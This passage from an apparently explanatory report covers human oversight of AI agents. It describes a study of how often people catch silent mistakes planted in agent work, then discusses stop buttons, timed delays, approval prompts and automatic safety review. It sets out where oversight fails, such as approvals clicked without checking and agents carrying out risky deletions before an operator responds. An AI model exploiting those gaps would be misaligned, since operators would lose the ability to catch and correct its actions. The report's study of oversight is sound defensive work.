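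People were also usually confident when they had missed the mistake. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful. The 16 people who caught one silent mistake and missed the other rated themselves, on average, about a point more thorough on the one they caught. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

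### What eye movements and typing showed

Gaze was a poor guide to whether someone was overseeing the agent well. Across all participants, those who fixed a silent mistake shifted their gaze less often and over shorter distances. But among participants who caught one mistake and missed the other, the difference in gaze shifts was no longer significant, and the difference in how often their eyes came to rest on something reversed. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish success from failure. Eye tracking could show how often an operator looks away from the headline, but counting glances at the agents wouldn't show whether the operator understood what they saw.

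Time was more informative. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They weren't typing for 62% of the time when they fixed it, compared with 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading and thinking, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the correction. Spending several minutes on an agent's work is demanding for an operator, who has to take that time from the headline.

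### Oversight over a session

Participants fixed 28% of the silent mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second. Over 91% did extra checking in both rounds, but more of them recognised the mistakes in the second. Before that round, they had seen the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. The improvement may have come from learning how the experiment worked. Operators don't get such results during their work unless somebody else checks what the agents have done. Average confidence in the tasks with silent mistakes hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

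A visible failure seems to have made people more careful for a short time. When a task with a silent mistake came right after one that had failed its tests, participants fixed 12 out of 24. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 out of 11. The difference was statistically significant, even after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, people caught about the same share of silent mistakes before and after a visible failure. If the short-lived effect is real, operators will be least careful after a run of good work, which is also when they are most likely to feel free to concentrate on the headline.

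The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the mistakes. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how many mistakes people would catch elsewhere. Unlike an operator, the participants had no other work and only one agent to deal with, and the program waited while they examined it. The study measures whether people can judge and repair an agent's work, but not whether they could do so while the agent was still changing it.

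### Stopping an agent in time

Once an operator notices a mistake, how quickly they can act on it depends on the software. Anthropic's desktop app has a stop button that interrupts Claude immediately. The user can also type a correction, which Claude reads after finishing its current action. CLEO similarly has a stop button and spoken instructions that take effect in the next cycle.

A correction lets the agent continue in a better direction, but it comes too late if the current action is a script that changes every price in the table. Stopping the agent is faster, but it leaves the table half changed. If the display replays edits with a delay, the agent may have finished before the operator presses stop.

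A short delay before a risky action helps only if it gives the operator enough time to notice the warning, check the action and stop it. Suppose the software announces "About to delete: old price list" and waits 10 seconds. An operator in the middle of writing a sentence takes 5 seconds to notice and then needs 20 to check whether any other page uses the list. The deletion goes ahead 15 seconds before they have an answer. With a timed delay, not responding amounts to agreeing. If the agent had to wait for approval instead, the list would be safe for as long as the operator kept writing.

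### Required watching and approval

OpenAI advises Codex users to be present when the agent changes settings for accounts, security or payments, and to avoid tasks involving secrets unless they can approve each step. Users can ignore this advice. Software could enforce it by pausing the agent whenever its window was out of sight, but then the operator could not work independently while the agent ran. During a four-minute payment, for example, the operator would have to keep the window in view the whole time, even if only the last click was irreversible.

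Requiring approval for that click would interrupt the operator much more briefly. How much time the operator loses overall depends on how many actions need approval. In Anthropic's coding app, Manual mode shows the proposed change and requires approval before Claude edits a file or runs a command. Another mode accepts file edits automatically but still requires approval for most commands. If every tool call needed approval, three agents working at the pace of those in the coding logs would interrupt the operator about every 8 seconds. Manual mode would interrupt less often, because some calls only read files, but probably still too often for anyone to write a headline. If only one call in fifty needed approval, the interruptions would be nearly seven minutes apart.

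Operators may also give better answers when they get fewer requests. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described approving commands without examining them. A click on "Allow" therefore doesn't show that the operator judged the action. The experiment suggests that a request should include evidence that could reveal a mistake. For example, "Delete the old price list?" is easy to approve without thinking, while "Delete the old price list? Two pages still use it" tells the operator why the deletion might be wrong.

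Asking for approval first makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's Cowork requires explicit permission before Claude permanently deletes any file. For reversible changes, the operator can decide afterwards. In *Working Through Representation*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) built a canvas where agents edit and rearrange notes directly and users can then keep or revert the changes. This lets the operator finish a sentence before reviewing the changes, but they still have to find the mistakes, and other agents may have built on them by then.

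Software can also do some of the approving. When users choose automatic approval in Cowork, Claude reviews each action for safety before carrying it out and blocks any it considers unsafe. This removes many interruptions and may well stop an agent from doing something dangerous. But the operator would probably still have to catch an error like a yearly price entered in the monthly column, since it isn't dangerous in the same way.
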